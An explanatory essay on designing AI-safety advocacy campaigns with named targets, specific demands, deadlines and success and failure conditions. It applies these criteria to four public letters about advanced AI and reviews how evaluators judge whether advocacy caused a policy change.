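# Targeted advocacy campaigns with clear success and failure conditions as a way to reduce AI risk

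## What is a targeted advocacy campaign, and why was it proposed for AI risk?

A targeted advocacy campaign asks a named decision-maker (the target) to take a specific action (the demand). The target must have the power to grant the demand. Organisers may also state in advance a victory condition, which is an observable event that counts as success, and a failure condition, which is an event or missed deadline that counts as defeat. For example, a group might ask a particular company to publish its safety test results by the end of the year. The campaign succeeds if the company publishes them by then and fails if it doesn't. A campaign for the industry to take safety more seriously would not qualify, because its target is vague at best and it demands no specific action.

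The risk is large-scale harm, up to human extinction, from AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. People might deliberately use such systems to do damage, for instance to build weapons. The systems might also pursue goals their makers never intended, and resist correction. Alignment is the problem of preventing this second outcome. Researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could come. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable models. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and their small number is one reason advocates find them attractive targets.

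Advocacy covers lobbying lawmakers and officials, applying public pressure through protest or the press, and privately persuading people who hold power inside a company. *15 levers to influence frontier AI companies*, a catalogue on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes legislation, lawsuits and industry standards, but also investment conditional on safety, pressure from suppliers of chips and data, customers' purchasing rules, and the supply of talented staff. For each of these, advocates can appeal to someone other than the developer.

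### A plan to change the industry

In *Reshaping the AI industry*, Ruthenis (2022) surveyed how people worried about AI risk might change the behaviour of those who build AI. The essay was published on 29 May on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about alignment. Many of the forum's contributors had become pessimistic about technical research that spring, and Ruthenis concluded that if nobody could solve alignment in the time left, effort should move to social means.

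Ruthenis gave three reasons for thinking that such advocacy could be worthwhile. First, developers who do not already care about safety may well ignore a reliable alignment method if it adds 10 per cent to the computing power needed to train a model. Second, far more AI research happens outside safety than within it. Ruthenis took up a rough estimate of 49 parts of other AI research to one part of safety research, at which the hours spent on alignment would double if every researcher moved 2 per cent of their time to it. Ruthenis was unsure of the ratio and conceded that doubling the hours would not double the progress. Third, anyone who wants to slow the field has to convince only a small number of identifiable people, because a few companies fund most of the progress, a few private and state bodies control most of the computing power, and the best researchers achieve far more than the typical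 one.

The essay sorts the available interventions into five types:

1. Direct appeals to insiders, meaning AI researchers and the leaders of AI companies, about the danger itself.
2. Indirect appeals to insiders, which attract them to safety work with better pay, career prospects or research problems.
3. Appeals to outsiders, meaning the general public and governments.
4. Safety research that suits the existing tastes of AI researchers, such as work on what happens inside a trained model.
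5. Changes to academic incentives and to researchers' sense of what makes a good project.

Advocacy in the usual sense relies on appeals, and the right appeal depends largely on whether the audience is insiders or outsiders. Insiders, such as AI researchers, have mostly heard the case for AI risk and dismissed it. Ruthenis borrowed a distinction from public opinion research between persuasion, which adds or changes beliefs, and framing, which changes how much weight people give to beliefs they already hold. Persuasion works badly on people who know a subject well, and framing works better. Advocates should therefore spend less time telling AI researchers new facts and more time recasting familiar ones. For the public, the advice is reversed, and the first attempt matters most because a failed one leaves listeners better informed and so harder to persuade.

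Appeals to insiders can address the whole industry, to make concern about safety respectable, or focus on its leaders. A very narrow project might consist of finding the arguments that would convince one very important person. Ruthenis preferred the narrow approach but had a caveat about durability, meaning whether a win is still in force and obeyed years later. Leading researchers can lose their standing when the field changes its methods, as most of the leaders of an older, rule-based school of AI did when machine learning took over. Ruthenis thought this danger was modest, assuming that leaders' views would quickly spread to everyone else.

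The essay lists ten useful outcomes that outsiders might campaign for. Several are laws: new regulation of AI development, a duty on major developers to spend a share of their budgets on safety, and oversight of the use of large quantities of computing power. Others would depend on businesses. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could refuse very large requests unless a safety committee had approved them. Suppliers could restrict the sale of specialised chips, and major investors could divest from the whole industry or from particular companies. The rest are greater public worry about very large models, pressure from celebrities and billionaires, political and social pressure on developers, and conditions that would let laboratories keep their research private for long periods.

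Some of these are easy to turn into demands. A cloud company, for example, can change its own terms of service, and anyone can read them to check whether it has. Policy researchers have also taken up this idea. The white paper *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines the role of computing providers as intermediaries in AI regulation. But no person or body can grant public worry, so a campaign to raise it has no target in the strict sense, though it may still do good.

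### Why clear conditions?

In the essay's discussion of insiders, Ruthenis favoured activism with "precise focused short-term objectives whose success or failure can be clearly evaluated". Ruthenis made a similar recommendation more forcefully when discussing outsiders, calling for "well-targeted interventions with easily evaluated victory/failure conditions".

The essay explicitly gives one reason for such campaigns, that organisers can quickly repeat and adjust them. If a campaign fails within three months, its organisers still have time to change the argument, the demand or the target. An effort to change an industry's culture might run for years before anyone could tell it was failing, which is too long for people who expect dangerous AI soon.

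A second reason is that Ruthenis expected most attempts to spread concern about AI safety to fail and a few to succeed enormously, and so thought many separate groups should try different and risky things. That advice is only practical if groups can recognise their failures and stop. This matters even more because Ruthenis expected no central body to direct them. If outsiders can tell whether a campaign worked, groups can learn from each other without having to report to anyone.

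Ruthenis's own account of persuasion, however, suggests that each failed attempt makes the next one harder. If so, repeated attempts are not independent trials, as repeated laboratory experiments are. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and an organiser who has approached all of them badly has no new ones to try. Ruthenis suggested small-scale trials for any project that might do harm if it failed. This helps with messages to the public, which can be tested on a few hundred people, but helps much less when the audience is one chief executive.

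Clear conditions could also guard against self-deception. Ruthenis called most interventions aimed at outsiders "deceptively ineffective" and warned that people who care above all about impact can slide into bad habits of thought or unethical practice. The essay does not explain how clear conditions would help, but organisers who have written down what would count as failure cannot so easily redescribe it as progress. Advocates who argue with insiders, such as researchers, soon find out whether they have convinced them. A petition or press campaign can take a great deal of work and produce plenty of visible activity without showing whether anyone has been persuaded, which would explain why Ruthenis wanted clear conditions especially for outsider work.

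Ruthenis allowed that the best moves might address diffuse factors instead of being measurable campaigns. Diffuse factors are background conditions, such as public concern, that make many other efforts easier. Later in the essay, Ruthenis rejected lying, manipulation and anything more extreme.

### An hour with EleutherAI

Ruthenis was building on an argument that a pseudonymous LessWrong user, lc, had made on 5 April 2022. Many contributors to the forum believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's, would probably kill everyone, and that alignment research would probably not prevent it. Given those beliefs, lc asked why so few of them tried to get the leading AGI researchers to stop.

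The model for the proposal was Israel's policy towards Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences, but it also encourages sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to get nuclear scientists to defect. An Israeli strategist who was told that Iran would eventually get the bomb would still continue these efforts, because each year of delay benefits the people who live through it. For AI, lc proposed only outreach and nonviolent resistance, directed at the staff of companies such as DeepMind. In lc's view, the more pessimistic people are about alignment, the more of their time they should spend on delaying AI.

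lc's worked example was a conversation with EleutherAI, a group that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded in July 2020 on the chat platform Discord. Its members wanted to make an open reproduction of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. By early 2022 they had released GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the world's largest open-source language model. lc judged that the group's conduct up to then had probably done more damage than OpenAI's, even though EleutherAI was smaller and less capable.

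When lc joined the group's Discord server, most of those involved already knew and accepted the arguments about AI risk. lc told members in the alignment channel, in effect, that they seemed to be hastening everyone's death. They replied with a post they kept ready for such criticism. lc had already read it, answered that it made no sense, and explained why even a slight delay in the arrival of AGI would be valuable. lc then argued politely with Gao and a couple of others for about an hour. By the end, some members had conceded that the group's published article on rotary embeddings, a technique for encoding each word's position in a text for a language model, had been a mistake. Some also admitted that they were perhaps too eager to publish interesting results, however dangerous. Shortly afterwards the group began, among other things, trying to use its models for alignment research.

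EleutherAI argued in *Why Release a Large Language Model* that several well-funded organisations were already acquiring large language models, that nobody could keep bad actors from getting them, and that society would do better to study and use them openly. Members also believed that their models were too far behind the frontier to advance it much, and that useful alignment research needed access to large models.

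lc felt that the conversation had helped, but had no idea whether the effect had lasted and was unsure whether the group's research had ever brought AGI closer. As a remedy, lc proposed an institution to do this work professionally. It could speak to the same people more than once, help them find other careers, and run A/B tests, in which organisers try two approaches on comparable groups and compare the results.

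Readers doubted that the approach would work elsewhere. One warned that a researcher who feels accused will also dismiss better arguments made later. The same reader suggested that bluntness had worked at EleutherAI only because its members already believed in the danger. lc agreed and expected that DeepMind and OpenAI would need a different approach.

### What would count as success?

If lc had set success and failure conditions beforehand, the episode would be easier to interpret. For example, the demand could have been that EleutherAI stop publishing explanations of techniques that make models more capable. The campaign would have succeeded if a year passed without a new explanation, and failed if one appeared. Anyone could have checked the group's website to see which had happened.

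The website could not have shown whether the campaign caused a quiet year, because one might have followed even if lc had never joined the server. EleutherAI's stock reply to critics, which lc had read before the conversation began, already alluded to the alignment work that the group took up afterwards. Its leadership also said it had delayed or withheld some discoveries because sharing them was dangerous. No one can directly observe a campaign's counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. Evaluators therefore distinguish attribution, which credits a stated share of a result to one campaign or organisation, from contribution, the weaker claim that the campaign helped bring about the result. On lc's account, even contribution is uncertain.

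The objections to lc's proposal and to Ruthenis's essay both concern whether a campaign that achieves the act it asks for would lower the risk. The researchers who agree to leave a company may be the ones who worried most about safety, leaving the least worried to finish the work. Other laboratories may hire replacements, although lc thought people with the necessary talent were too scarce for that. One reader of the essay objected that even winning the whole industry over to caution would only buy time, because someone would still have to solve the technical problem, and Ruthenis accepted that this work would remain. Ruthenis was also wary of superficial success with outsiders, and expected that lobbying for AI laws would tend to produce badly aimed bans full of loopholes.

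The three answers can differ. A cloud company might announce, as a campaign had asked, that it will refuse very large requests for computing power unless a safety committee approves them. But it might have done so because a regulator was about to require it, and it might fill the committee with people who approve everything, as Ruthenis feared would happen with mandatory oversight in general.

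## What makes a campaign's success or failure easy to judge?

It is easiest to judge whether the target did what the campaign asked, provided the organisers worded the demand well. Community organisers and advocacy evaluators have long worked on how to word demands, mostly in fields such as housing and international development. The Midwest Academy, a Chicago school for organisers, teaches a one-page strategy chart with columns for goals, the organisation's resources, the people who care about the issue, the decision-maker and the tactics.

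The goals column in the Midwest Academy's (2015) chart has three levels. In its example, the long-term goal is affordable housing for all. The intermediate goal, which is what the campaign is trying to win now, is a state housing trust fund for people on low incomes. The short-term goal is to get one legislator, Representative Smith, to vote yes on the bill. The short-term goal is easier to judge than the long-term one because anyone can look up how Smith voted, while nobody could say on what day affordable housing for all had been achieved.

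### Six criteria

A campaign needs a named target with the power to do what it asks. The Midwest Academy says the target should be "always a person with a name, not an institution". For a campaign about cloud computing, the chief executive of one cloud company would be a good target. "The AI industry" would be a bad target, and so would a junior researcher at the company, who might agree with the campaign but be unable to change anything. The result is about as easy to judge when the target is a body that votes, such as a parliament. Naming a person matters more for winning, because organisers can work out what that person wants and fears. If they have no influence over that person, they can add a secondary target who does, such as a large customer.

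The act a campaign demands must be specific enough that supporters and opponents would agree on whether it had happened. "Publish the results of your biological-weapons tests before you release a model" meets this standard, but "take biosecurity seriously" doesn't, because any company can claim to do so already. In an annotated copy of the chart, the Midwest Academy describes goals as victories to win, "not accomplishments or tasks". Collecting 50,000 signatures would count as a task. The same copy advises organisers to note every provision of the policy they want, since each one gains supporters or opponents. Specifying the provisions also makes it harder for a target to grant the demand in name only.

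A campaign without a deadline can never be judged a failure, because its organisers can always say that the answer is still to come. A good deadline is specific, such as "before the company's next annual meeting" rather than "as soon as possible". An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a coalition that wanted to limit oil shale leasing on 2.5 million acres of public land in the western United States. The coalition's funders thought the next few months offered the best chance of progress, so it had to ask whether it could persuade the regulators in that time, as well as whether the land was worth protecting.

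Outsiders also need a public record of the result, such as a recorded vote or a published contract or policy. An executive's private assurance that the company will be more careful doesn't provide one. Some AI demands are therefore easier to judge than others. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a report, but training happens inside data centres, and outsiders may not learn of a large training run until the finished model appears.

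Many campaigns win only part of what they ask for, so organisers should set a threshold for partial success. Tsui, Hearn and Young (2014), in the Overseas Development Institute guide *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy*, advise evaluators to decide while designing the evaluation how they will judge an outcome that is only partly achieved, or that takes much more time and money than planned. In the campaign for test results, organisers might count publication for every new model as a win, publication for the flagship model alone as a partial win, and a summary without figures as a defeat. "Any step in the right direction" would be a bad threshold because a press release could meet it.

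A campaign can also win the policy it demanded and never see it carried out. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article describes a framework, from the consultancy Redstone Strategy Group, that divides policy change into agenda-setting, adoption and implementation. Users score nine conditions from 1 to 5, including a feasible solution, a mobilised public and champions among the decision-makers. They average each stage's scores to estimate the chance of getting through it, then multiply the chances for the remaining stages, because strength at one stage cannot always make up for weakness at another. Suppose the chances are 80 per cent for reaching the agenda, 50 per cent for adoption and 50 per cent for implementation. The campaign then has a 40 per cent chance of seeing its policy adopted but only a 20 per cent chance of seeing it carried out. If it counts adoption as victory, there is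 an even chance that a victory will bring no benefit.

Organisers should also write down a failure condition before they begin, such as "we have failed if the company releases its next model without the results, or if 31 December passes without them". The condition can cover failure before the deadline, because a target may refuse publicly, or a bill may fail in committee, months earlier. "We will review our progress at the end of the year" is not a failure condition, because it doesn't specify what would count as failure.

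Some evaluators doubt that success in advocacy can be defined this fully in advance. Tsui and colleagues warn against methods that hold organisers strictly to a plan, since objectives can change at short notice and nobody can predict which action will have which effect. The Stanford Social Innovation Review framework was partly meant to answer a 2011 article by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, who thought policymaking so chaotic that funders should assess advocates rather than campaigns. These objections apply more to fixed plans than to fixed measures of success. Organisers can change their tactics every week while keeping the same demand and date. If they have to change the demand, they can record the old one as lost or abandoned and set a date for the new one. Teles and Schmitt do have a point about single campaigns, because a capable group can lose a good one through bad luck. Its record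 over several campaigns is better evidence of its skill.

### From public worry to a demand

Suppose a group wants to "make the public worry about AI". This aim has no target, action or deadline. The group could instead aim to raise the share of adults who tell pollsters they are very worried from 30 to 40 per cent within a year. It could then tell whether it had met its goal, but it would still have no particular person or institution to ask for action, and one AI accident in the news could move the polls more than the campaign did.

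To choose a demand, the group has to decide whose action would bring the danger to the public's attention. It might choose the chief executive of one frontier developer, who controls what people see when they sign up for the company's chatbot. The group could demand that, by 30 June 2027, the sign-up page display a short notice of the most serious risks the company has found in its newest model, with a link to the test results. Anyone could check the page, and the group could save dated copies. A notice that named the risks by the deadline would be a win, and one that appeared only in the company's help pages would be a partial win. The group would accept defeat if the chief executive publicly refused or the deadline passed with no notice anywhere.

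This demand meets all six criteria, but it serves the original aim much less well. Most people click past notices, so the company could comply without worrying anyone. Only its new users would see the notice, whereas worried voters, journalists and officials might have helped dozens of other campaigns. The group might still prefer the notice, because by July it would know whether to try something else. It would help to write the original aim beside the demand, as organisers do when they fill in the top line of the Midwest Academy's chart, labelled "What you really want".

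### Four public letters

Open letters are hard to write in a way that meets these criteria, because their organisers want many people to sign and each added detail can give someone a reason not to.

The earliest of four prominent letters about advanced AI is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The letter asked for an immediate break of six months or more, during which "all AI labs" would train nothing "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. It has 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

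The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) describes the call as specific and says it did not cover all AI research or products already on the market. The limit was less exact, because the letter applied it to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4 and the FAQ to models "larger" than GPT-4, which is a different test, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size. FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", but Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not say how anyone would verify it. If the companies did not agree, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. This comes close to a failure condition for the appeal to companies, although FLI gave no date for it.

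The campaign clearly failed to win the pause it demanded. Gizmodo (2023) reported that over the next six months OpenAI kept working on newer and more capable models while Meta and Amazon moved resources into AI.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has the clearest deadline of the four. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two non-profits, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. They urge governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Red lines are bans on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to ever allow, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

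The organisers endorse no particular red lines and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. In their list of next steps, they also suggest a much lower mark for the end of 2026 than the agreement with enforcement called for in the text that people signed. States could have initiated a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations, or a group of willing countries could have issued a ministerial statement that opens talks on a treaty. If a few ministers issue such a statement in December, the organisers could claim success based on that list, even though the campaign would have failed by the standard in the signed text.

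By late July 2026 the organisers had reported six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty, but no agreement. They had hoped states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February. In their account of progress, they mention a workshop during the summit but no endorsement. In early October the campaign had neither won nor lost, with less than three months left.

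The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched its second letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It has no addressee or deadline. By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

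The statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence and its press release define the term differently. The statement's page defines superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), requires only that it outperform them at most such tasks, so a system could meet one definition and not the other. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". No prohibition has followed, but nobody has missed a deadline or refused a request.

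Employees of frontier AI companies published the fourth letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to create the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As The Decoder pointed out, they asked only for the means to slow down if necessary, not for a stop or a pause. A launch-day copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

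The word "support" makes this demand hard to judge. A research grant, a diplomatic dialogue or a sentence in a presidential speech could each count as support, and the demand has no deadline. Nolan (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague" in the Fortune report *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but neither company needed much persuading. Amodei had signed it himself. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the text and that he had raised the matter with the White House. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called for coordinated pacing in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), but they addressed the companies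 rather than the federal government.

| | Pause letter, 2023 | Red Lines, 2025 | Superintelligence, 2025 | Pacing the Frontier, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named target with power | Partly: "all AI labs" | Partly: governments in general | No | Mostly: the US government, but no official |
| Specific act | Mostly: stop training above a loosely defined limit | Partly: agree on lines not yet chosen | Partly: a prohibition, with two definitions | No: "support" |
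| Deadline | Yes: immediately | Yes: end of 2026 | No | No |
| Public record | Partly: no method of checking | Yes: the text of an agreement | Partly: a law would be public | Partly: some forms of support would be public |
| Partial success | No | Partly: the opening of talks | No | No |
| Failure condition | Partly: a fallback without a date | Partly: implied by the deadline | No | No |
| Result by October 2026 | Lost | Undecided | Impossible to score | Impossible to score |

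The pause letter scores among the highest in the table on these criteria, but it is also the only campaign that clearly failed. Meeting the criteria doesn't make a campaign more likely to succeed, but it does make failure much harder to hide.

The employees' letter could have made a more specific demand, such as asking the Secretary of Commerce to fund, by the end of 2026, a public programme for checking how much computing power each developer uses in training. Fewer people would probably have signed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the loose wording on these grounds in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the letter was about as explicit as it could be without losing important names. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed because he thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI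 development, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy signed despite opposing a stop.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction from AI for many years, thought the letter gave up too much by using the phrase "emerging risks", because readers would take it to mean today's security failures while some signatories had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but still thought it was the right choice. He is probably right, since the letter was meant to show how many insiders are worried, but it is nearly useless for judging whether the government has responded.

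### Can a campaign claim a benefit it did not name?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed that its 2023 letter had an effect even though its demand for a six-month pause was not met. FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI Development* (2023) credited the letter with starting the worldwide conversation about AI risk. It also listed developments since the letter: the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls had found widespread public concern. In *The Pause Letter*, written for the first anniversary, FLI's executive director Aguirre (2024) again claimed that the letter had sparked a global debate.

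Some of the evidence comes from outside FLI. Six months after the letter, journalists still used it as a reference point for what had changed, as in MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023). It is less certain whether the debate would have happened without the letter. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than four months before the letter and GPT-4 eight days before it, and both would have drawn attention to AI anyway. FLI's list shows that certain events came after the letter, but not that the letter caused them.

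The organisers' account of their aim also shifted. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working towards more powerful models. He said this only after the six months were over, but if he never expected a pause, the public demand was a poor test of what he was trying to do. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Aguirre hoped that a coming British summit would lead to "slowing down" AI, which the reporter called "a subtle reframing" of the original goal.

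A change in the debate could still be a real benefit, and an evaluation should include it. Tsui and colleagues want organisers to record knock-on effects, good and bad. But these effects shouldn't alter the verdict on whether the demand was met, because a group that can choose its benefit afterwards, from everything that happened in six months, will nearly always find one. The group would also have to search as hard for harms as for benefits. Gizmodo joked that the pause had been "more like a firing gun", and publicity about how powerful AI had become may well have attracted investors as well as critics.

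Organisers can avoid this problem by naming the second aim beforehand. If they publicly announced that they expected a refusal, the target would feel safe in refusing. But they could give a funder or an outside evaluator a dated note predicting that no company will pause and that at least one legislature will hold hearings on extreme AI risk within six months. The note would show that the hearings weren't chosen as an aim in hindsight, though it wouldn't prove that the letter caused them.

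The Future of Life Institute (FLI) partly defined success for its later statement. It declared in advance that the purpose was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge requires people not only to agree but also to know that others agree, and to know that the others know it. A public list of signatures is a sensible way to create this. But FLI did not state how many signatures would be enough, and the total is unclear, since FLI's list of open letters gives 134,015 for the same statement.

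### Victory conditions and theories of victory

A victory condition defines success for only one campaign. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, uses the military term "theory of victory" for an account of how a series of wins would lead to safety. It combines an endgame with a strategy for reaching it. The endgame is a state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully.

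The standards for an endgame and the strategy to reach it are far higher than for a campaign. The endgame should be expected to last for hundreds or thousands of years, and should not lock humanity into a bad or mediocre future. The strategy must be plausible, guide people's actions, and work whether powerful AI comes soon or late and whether it is easy or hard to make safe. Convergence Analysis's example of an implausible strategy is persuading every major company to voluntarily stop developing advanced AI at once.

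The group discusses three candidates without choosing between them. The first is an indefinite international moratorium on AI beyond some threshold, which would need unprecedented cooperation and tight control of computing power. The second is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, with the power to keep everyone else safe, but mistakes in its design could lock in a terrible future. The third is to develop defensive uses of AI faster than offensive ones, but companies may lack the incentive, and nobody can reliably predict which uses will turn out to be defensive.

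Nuclear weapons prompted similar proposals. The physicist Niels Bohr interested President Roosevelt in coordination with the Soviet Union but failed to persuade Churchill. Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm. Convergence Analysis holds that the world is still not secure, because mutual deterrence works only if the nuclear powers behave rationally. On this view, arms-control campaigners could win one treaty after another without making the world secure.

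The same gap appears in the letters. If every company had paused for six months in 2023, FLI would have won outright, but all of them could have resumed training in the seventh month. Fortune reported that FLI wanted companies and academics to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that outside experts could audit. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is closer to a description of an endgame, since it sets out a prohibition and the conditions for lifting it, but it contains no strategy, which helps explain why it rates poorly as a demand.

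A theory of victory can also lead a group away from measurable work. Convergence Analysis suggests that people who cannot choose between theories might prefer work that supports several of them, such as raising public awareness of AI risk. A group that did this would have little chance of knowing whether it was succeeding. If it campaigned for the notice on the sign-up page instead, it would know by July 2027 whether it had won, but it might never know whether the win had brought any endgame closer.

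## How can one tell whether the campaign caused the result?

Suppose the developer puts a notice of its model's risks on the sign-up page before the deadline. The group that demanded the notice has met its victory condition, but the developer may have had its own reasons for posting it. Its lawyers might have wanted protection against lawsuits, or a rival might have posted a similar notice a month earlier. To credit the campaign, an evaluator has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what the developer would have put on the page without the campaign.

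### Similar campaigns, opposite results

In a 2011 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared two American campaigns that used similar methods. In one, advocates of health care reform had worked for decades and spent hundreds of millions of dollars. They settled the outline of the policy in advance, sought common ground with small businesses that could have blocked it, and encouraged television producers to include stories about people without insurance. By 2007 they had set aside tens of millions of dollars for grassroots pressure on key legislators. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010.

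Environmental groups campaigned just as hard for cap and trade, a system that limits total carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. They united behind this one policy, won support from large businesses, and had help from former vice president Al Gore, whose climate film had won an Oscar. But their bill never reached the Senate floor.

The success of health reform is, on its own, poor evidence that its campaign's methods work, because a failed campaign for another bill used much the same methods. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference in outcome "may have been mainly a function of dumb luck". Two cases cannot prove this, because the bills also differed in their costs and their opponents.

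Many other people had also contributed to health reform. Researchers at Dartmouth College had shown how to contain costs while improving services, and political organisers had worked for progressive candidates without focusing on health. When one organisation benefits from another's work, an evaluator can easily give the first too much credit and the second too little.

A method's past success is also an unreliable guide to how well it will work next time, partly because opponents adapt. According to Teles and Schmitt, flooding Congress with phone calls was once a good way to demonstrate mass support, but it became nearly useless once everyone did it. Public interest lawsuits lost some of their force after the 1970s, as the organisations they targeted learned to fight back. An early win can also rouse opponents who had not been paying attention.

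More than a decade later, in an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. A polluter survives day after day because the chamber is nearly always empty. Advocates have to load the bullet, which takes long preparation, but when it fires depends mostly on chance. Teles warned that a group with a terrible strategy might pass a bill because it got lucky.

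### How often does lobbying succeed?

The most useful base rates come from Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues' *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2008 manuscript, published as a book in 2009). They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials on 98 issues in US federal policy between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years. They chose the issues by selecting lobbyists at random, weighted towards more active organisations, and asking each one about the last issue they had dealt with. The sample therefore includes obscure efforts that made no progress, which most studies of lobbying miss.

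Policy had changed on 30 of the 98 issues after two years and on 40 after four. Of those 40 changes, 27 were significant and 13 were modest. A commentator at the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, thought a 40 per cent rate of change was impressively high for Washington, and argued that even the cleverest lobbyists do not know which policies will change or when.

This is not the success rate of a typical campaign, because several sides may want different changes to the same policy, and a side that defends the existing policy wins when nothing happens. The researchers' estimate for sides that challenge existing policy is a better guide for a group that wants a new AI law. Those sides had an estimated 17 per cent chance of getting at least a modest change within two years if their resources relative to their opponents' were at the 20th percentile, and 32 per cent at the 80th. After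 four years, relative resources no longer predicted their success.

The side that spent more on lobbying got its preferred outcome on only 52 per cent of the 64 issues where Baumgartner and colleagues could compare spending. According to the synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. The researchers don't conclude that money is useless, since wealthy groups attract wealthy opponents and only 19 issues had a large imbalance between the sides.

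The president's position mattered much more. In the researchers' model, a side defending existing policy had an 88 per cent chance of preserving it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, but only 29 per cent if it was. An evaluator who ignores the president's position may credit campaigners with a result the president brought about. For example, the protest group ACT UP and other citizen groups wanted manufacturers to be allowed to make generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying a licence fee. Drug companies opposed them, and Congress dropped a provision allowing this from a trade bill. President Clinton then introduced it by executive order, but we cannot tell from this how much the groups had influenced him.

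Bad luck could also ruin a promising campaign. Nearly 100 groups backed the repeal of a 3 per cent federal tax on telecommunications, and nobody had organised against them. The economy then weakened, Congress lost interest in tax cuts outside the president's plan, and the repeal failed.

With a two-year deadline, all 68 issues that had not changed by then would have counted as failures, although policy changed on at least ten of them in the following two years. Lobbying on 62 of the 98 issues had begun before the first two-year period and continued after it. People who expect dangerous AI soon may have to set short deadlines, but missing one is only weak evidence that the demand was unwinnable.

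### Building a case for contribution

Professional evaluators replied to Teles and Schmitt on the Stanford Social Innovation Review's website. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute agreed that evaluators can rarely establish exactly who caused a change, but thought they could still help advocates write down their assumptions and later find out which were wrong. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation complained that the article did not cite the many tools developed over the previous decade. Lisa Ranghelli of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy described studies of advocacy groups in 13 states, which checked the groups' claims with policymakers, peers and the media.

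Teles and Schmitt answered that one of these evaluation tools lets evaluators model a campaign by choosing from a menu of 43 activities and outcomes. Choosing from the menu still requires judgement, which they thought evaluators should admit. They also thought that most of the tools recorded a campaign's progress but neglected the opposition forming against it. There was little disagreement about causation, since none of the evaluators claimed to be able to divide the credit precisely.

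Most evaluators therefore aim to show contribution instead of attribution. The European Evaluation Society recommends contribution analysis for advocacy because an organisation can use it to show how it helped without claiming a share of the result. The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed the method, which has six steps:

1. State the causal question, such as whether a group helped to get a clause on safety testing into a state law.
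2. Set out how the campaign was supposed to work, along with its assumptions and any rival explanations. In this case, the group sends a draft to the bill's sponsor, her staff read it, she adopts the clause, and it survives the committee.
3. Gather the existing evidence for each link.
4. Write an account of the campaign's contribution and look for the places where a sceptic would attack it.
5. Collect more evidence on those weak links.
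6. Revise the account, and repeat the earlier steps if it is still weak.

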